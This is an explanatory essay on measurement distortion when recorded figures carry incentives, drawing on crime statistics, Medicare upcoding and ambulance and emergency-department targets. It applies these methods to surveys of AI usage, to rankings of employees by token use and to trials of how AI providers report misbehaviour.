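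Similarly, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS), police-recorded crime in England and Wales rose between the years ending March 2015 and March 2019 because the police had improved their recording, while the crime survey generally showed crime continuing to fall. Violent offences accounted for most of the difference, and the two trends were similar without them. The two sources had also diverged between 2005 and 2012, which the ONS had earlier interpreted as a sign that the police were gradually following the recording rules less closely.

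The statistics regulator removed the police figures' accreditation in 2014 (Office for Statistics Regulation, *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales*, 2024). Humpherson writes in a letter about the 2024 review that police forces have since made significant improvements (*Review of the quality of police recorded crime statistics*).

ONS considers the survey a better guide to long-term trends because changes in reporting and recording do not affect it. But the survey covers only people living in households, which excludes those in care homes, and victims of domestic abuse may not want to discuss the abuse with an interviewer. *Conflicting trends in violent crime* investigates seven possible reasons why the two sources disagree about violence and points out that both have at times lost their official quality approval. Francis and Walby (2026) note in *Conflicting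 trends and volume estimates in violent crime* that ONS itself rates the survey as only moderately reliable for violence.

An AI provider could ask a random sample of users whether a reply had misled them in the past month and whether they had reported it. If complaints doubled but the share of users who said they had been misled stayed the same, the provider may have made complaining easier. The survey would miss lies that users didn't notice.

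### Linking a survey to AI usage

Anthropic has linked survey answers to usage logs, though to study work rather than misbehaviour. It launched its Economic Index Survey in April 2026 and matched about 9,700 respondents to their use of Claude from mid-May to early June. It randomly sampled up to 20 sessions per person and excluded anyone with fewer than five.

The survey asked people what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own, which Anthropic calls reported exposure. Anthropic compared the answers with observed exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that people already use Claude for. Occupations with higher observed exposure tended to have higher reported exposure, but reported exposure was systematically higher than observed exposure. Anthropic concludes that respondents "use AI for more than we give it credit for".

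The comparison does not establish this, because the survey asked what AI could do, while the log records what people have asked Claude to do. A translator who thinks AI could do half of her work but gives it a tenth would create the same gap even if the log were complete. Anthropic offers another explanation, that few people do every task in their occupation. If five of an occupation's 20 tasks appear in the logs, its observed exposure is 25%. A worker who does only eight of those 20 tasks, including all five in the logs, could correctly report about 63%.

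The respondents are also an unusual group. About 30% worked in computing and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US employees, and only 12% were women. The survey excluded people who rarely use Claude, and those who like AI may have been more willing to answer. Anthropic acknowledges these problems. It reports that 86% of respondents said AI had made them faster and 69% said it had improved the quality of their work, but these answers may partly reflect enthusiasm for AI.

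A closer equivalent of the crime survey would ask people which tasks they had given to AI in the past week and which products they had used. Anthropic could then compare each person's answers with their sessions and estimate how much work they did with competing products. It would need records from employers to find out whether the work was useful.

### The same person under two payment rules

Paying an organisation based on what it records can change how it keeps records. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people, pays private insurers more for patients with more serious recorded diagnoses. In traditional Medicare, diagnoses do not affect most payments to doctors and hospitals. In *Upcoding*, Geruso and Layton (2020) estimate that patients in private plans get risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same patients would get in traditional Medicare. They calculate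 that the higher scores cost the public billions of dollars.

Patients choose their plans, so private plans could have higher scores because sicker people prefer them or because the plans record more illness. A county's average score helps to separate these explanations. If private plans attracted sicker people but recorded illness in the same way as traditional Medicare, the county's average would not change as people moved between them. Suppose instead that everyone in the county would score 1.0 in traditional Medicare, and private plans record 10% more illness. The county's average would then rise from 1.02 to 1.04 as the share of people in private plans grew from 20% to 40%.

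A score can rise without fraud, because an insurer that earns more for each diagnosis may look harder for real illnesses, and some patients may benefit. To find out if this happened, researchers would have to check whether the additional diagnoses were correct and whether the patients were treated for them.

A company can use the same approach if only some departments rank employees by token use. It could compare employees' use before and after they transfer from a department that doesn't rank them to one that does, but their work may have changed at the same time. The company's average across all departments is more informative when whole teams move without changing their work.

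An auditor can compare labels even more cleanly. Suppose an AI vendor pays a penalty for each failure its staff classify as severe. The auditor could give the same 500 conversations to those staff and to reviewers with no stake in the result. If the staff classify 20 of them as severe and the reviewers classify 50 as severe, the difference cannot come from the conversations.

### Response times just inside a target

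A target with a fixed limit gives people an incentive to record results just inside it. In England, ambulance services had to reach 75% of the calls they classified as potentially life-threatening within eight minutes. From 2002, the government published an annual star rating for each service, and chief executives of services that did badly could lose their jobs. Bevan and Hamblin (2009) report in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* that about a third of the services had "corrected" some response times. Some of these services recorded an unusually large number of calls at eight minutes or just under, and far fewer just over.

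Inspectors measured the drop by fitting a line to the number of calls at each response time between 7:01 and 8:00 minutes. They extended the line to predict how many calls should have taken between 8:01 and 9:00, then compared the prediction with the recorded number. In most of the cases they judged significant, the recorded number fell outside the range that should contain the true number 95% of the time.

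If staff had moved late calls into the minute used for the prediction, that minute would contain too many calls, and the line could predict too many for the next one. Economists usually reduce this problem by leaving out results near the limit on both sides. They fit a smooth curve to the rest and calculate

**excess mass = sum over intervals just inside the limit of (observed count − expected count)**

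Suppose the curve predicts 700 calls between 7:30 and 8:00 and 1,200 between 8:00 and 9:00, but the record contains 850 and 1,050. The excess mass is 150 calls, and 150 are missing just after the limit. If the service answered 10,000 calls, moving those 150 inside the limit raised its score by 1.5 percentage points.

This calculation cannot show whether staff altered the times or crews drove faster when they were about to miss the target. Innocent rounding can also cause a pile-up. One service had a spike at every whole minute because staff entered many of the times by hand and rounded them. An investigator could distinguish these explanations by comparing the recorded times with an independent source, such as the vehicles' satellite positions.

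The inspectors estimated that corrections had improved a service's performance by at most 6%, while reported performance had improved by up to 20% since 1999. The number of services meeting the eight-minute target rose from 3 in 2000–2001 to 26 in 2004–2005. For less urgent calls, which had no eight-minute target in the ratings, only one service reached the same standard in each of those years. Wales and Scotland had the same target for life-threatening calls but no star ratings, and both continued to reach fewer than 60% of those calls in time.

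These comparisons suggest that the ratings led to real improvements as well as some gaming. Services differed fivefold in the share of calls they classified as life-threatening, and staff at many services alleged that colleagues had reclassified calls to meet the target. Inspectors found hard evidence of this only once. Bevan and Hamblin recommend also measuring how often patients' hearts start beating again after a cardiac arrest. If reported response times improved but that rate did not rise, that would be a reason to doubt the times.

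### A pile-up with fewer deaths

*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) uses an independent outcome of this kind, patient deaths, to study another English target, which required emergency departments to treat patients within four hours. The paper uses the pile-up near the limit to estimate how long patients would have waited without the target. The target shortened visits by 21 minutes for the patients it affected, and their death rate fell by 14%.

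Changes to the recorded times alone would not explain why fewer patients died. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them to hospital, so shorter waits may not account for all the deaths avoided. The target therefore changed medical decisions in ways that may have been costly, but the pile-up does not prove that patients gained nothing.

A company that shows employees a minimum for spending on AI tools, as Salesforce did, could check whether spending clusters just above it. If the minimum is $100 and many people finish the month at $101 but few at $99, they are probably responding to the minimum. The company could then check whether colleagues used the work from the sessions that took people over the minimum as often as work from earlier sessions. If they did, the minimum may have encouraged useful experiments.

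England has since changed its ambulance standard. According to the Nuffield Trust's *Ambulance response times*, services are now expected to reach life-threatening cases in seven minutes on average, and the clock stops only when the most appropriate help arrives. Under the old standard, changing a recorded time from 8:05 to 7:55 turned a failure into a success. Now it takes only ten seconds off one of the times being averaged. Services have consistently missed the targets since early 2021.

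### Announcing a score to different groups

An experiment can show more directly how a score affects behaviour. Bevan and Hamblin describe one, led by the health researcher Judith Hibbard, that used a report ranking 24 hospitals in Wisconsin. For one group of hospitals, the researchers publicised the report widely, including in the local newspaper. They sent a report only to the managers of a second group and nothing to a third.

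The hospitals in the public report made significantly greater efforts to improve quality than either of the other groups. Managers of the poorly rated hospitals acted because they worried about their reputations, even though patients did not move to better-rated hospitals. This suggests that publishing a score can matter much more than sharing it privately. But greater effort does not by itself show that patients did better.

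When an organisation cannot permanently leave one group out, it can tell groups about a score at different dates. The estimated effect is then

**(announced group after − before) − (waiting group after − before)**

Suppose teams that learn of a token ranking go from 100 million to 160 million tokens a month, while teams that have not yet been told go from 100 million to 110 million. The ranking added about 50 million. The other 10 million would probably have come anyway, for example because of a new model.

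The comparison group should contain only teams that have not yet learned of the ranking. Suppose the first group's use is still growing by 20 million tokens a month when the second group learns of the ranking and increases its use by the same amount. Subtracting one increase from the other gives zero, although the ranking affected both groups.

A regulator could use a similar design for AI providers by randomly choosing 10 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and announcing that it will publish their rates. Independent reviewers would measure all 20 before and after the announcement. If only the published rates improved, providers probably concentrated on what the public could see. If all 20 improved equally, the cause might be better general training or some outside change, and the regulator would need to compare against providers that had received no announcement to tell which.

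### A trial for a company that ranks AI use

Suppose a software company with 400 teams wants to know whether a token ranking is worth having. It tells all employees at the start that it records their AI use, so the later announcement changes only whether they are ranked. After three months of measurement, it randomly selects 200 teams to be ranked from April. The others join in July. The company should randomise whole teams because colleagues talk to each other and often share work.

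The log would store tokens, sessions, products and the version of the counting software. The main outcome would be the number of changes in the code repository that are still in use after 60 days. Reviewers would adjust for the difficulty of each change without knowing who made it, whether the team was ranked or how much AI the team had used. This outcome should not affect the ranking or pay, or employees would have a reason to game it as well.

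The company would also need to separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of changes in recording. If it plans to update its counting software, it could install the update in May for a random half of the teams in each group. It could also survey employees anonymously about how much work they do on personal accounts.

| What the company sees | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Logged tokens rise after the ranking starts, but lasting work does not | Inflation |
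| Logged tokens and lasting work both rise | Real adoption |
| Logged tokens rise, use of personal accounts falls and lasting work stays the same | Existing use has moved into the log |
| Logged tokens jump when the software changes, in ranked and unranked teams alike | A recording change |
| Logged tokens fall, and lasting work falls too | Employees are avoiding a useful tool |

The top row could also reflect people learning a new tool, who may use it heavily for months before they produce more. To test this, the company could end the ranking in October for half of the teams, again chosen at random. If token use fell sharply in those teams but lasting work did not, much of the use was probably for show.

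Even a large company may struggle to detect a modest benefit. Suppose a team makes 40 lasting changes a month on average, and the difference between its monthly output before and after April varies between teams with a standard deviation of 10. With 200 teams in each group, the standard error of the estimated effect is

**10 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 1**

A study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level if the effect is about 2.8 times the standard error. The company could therefore reliably detect an increase as small as about 2.8 changes a month, or 7%. With only 20 teams in each group, the smallest increase it could reliably detect would be about 22%, so a ranking that raised output by 10% could easily appear to have raised only token use.
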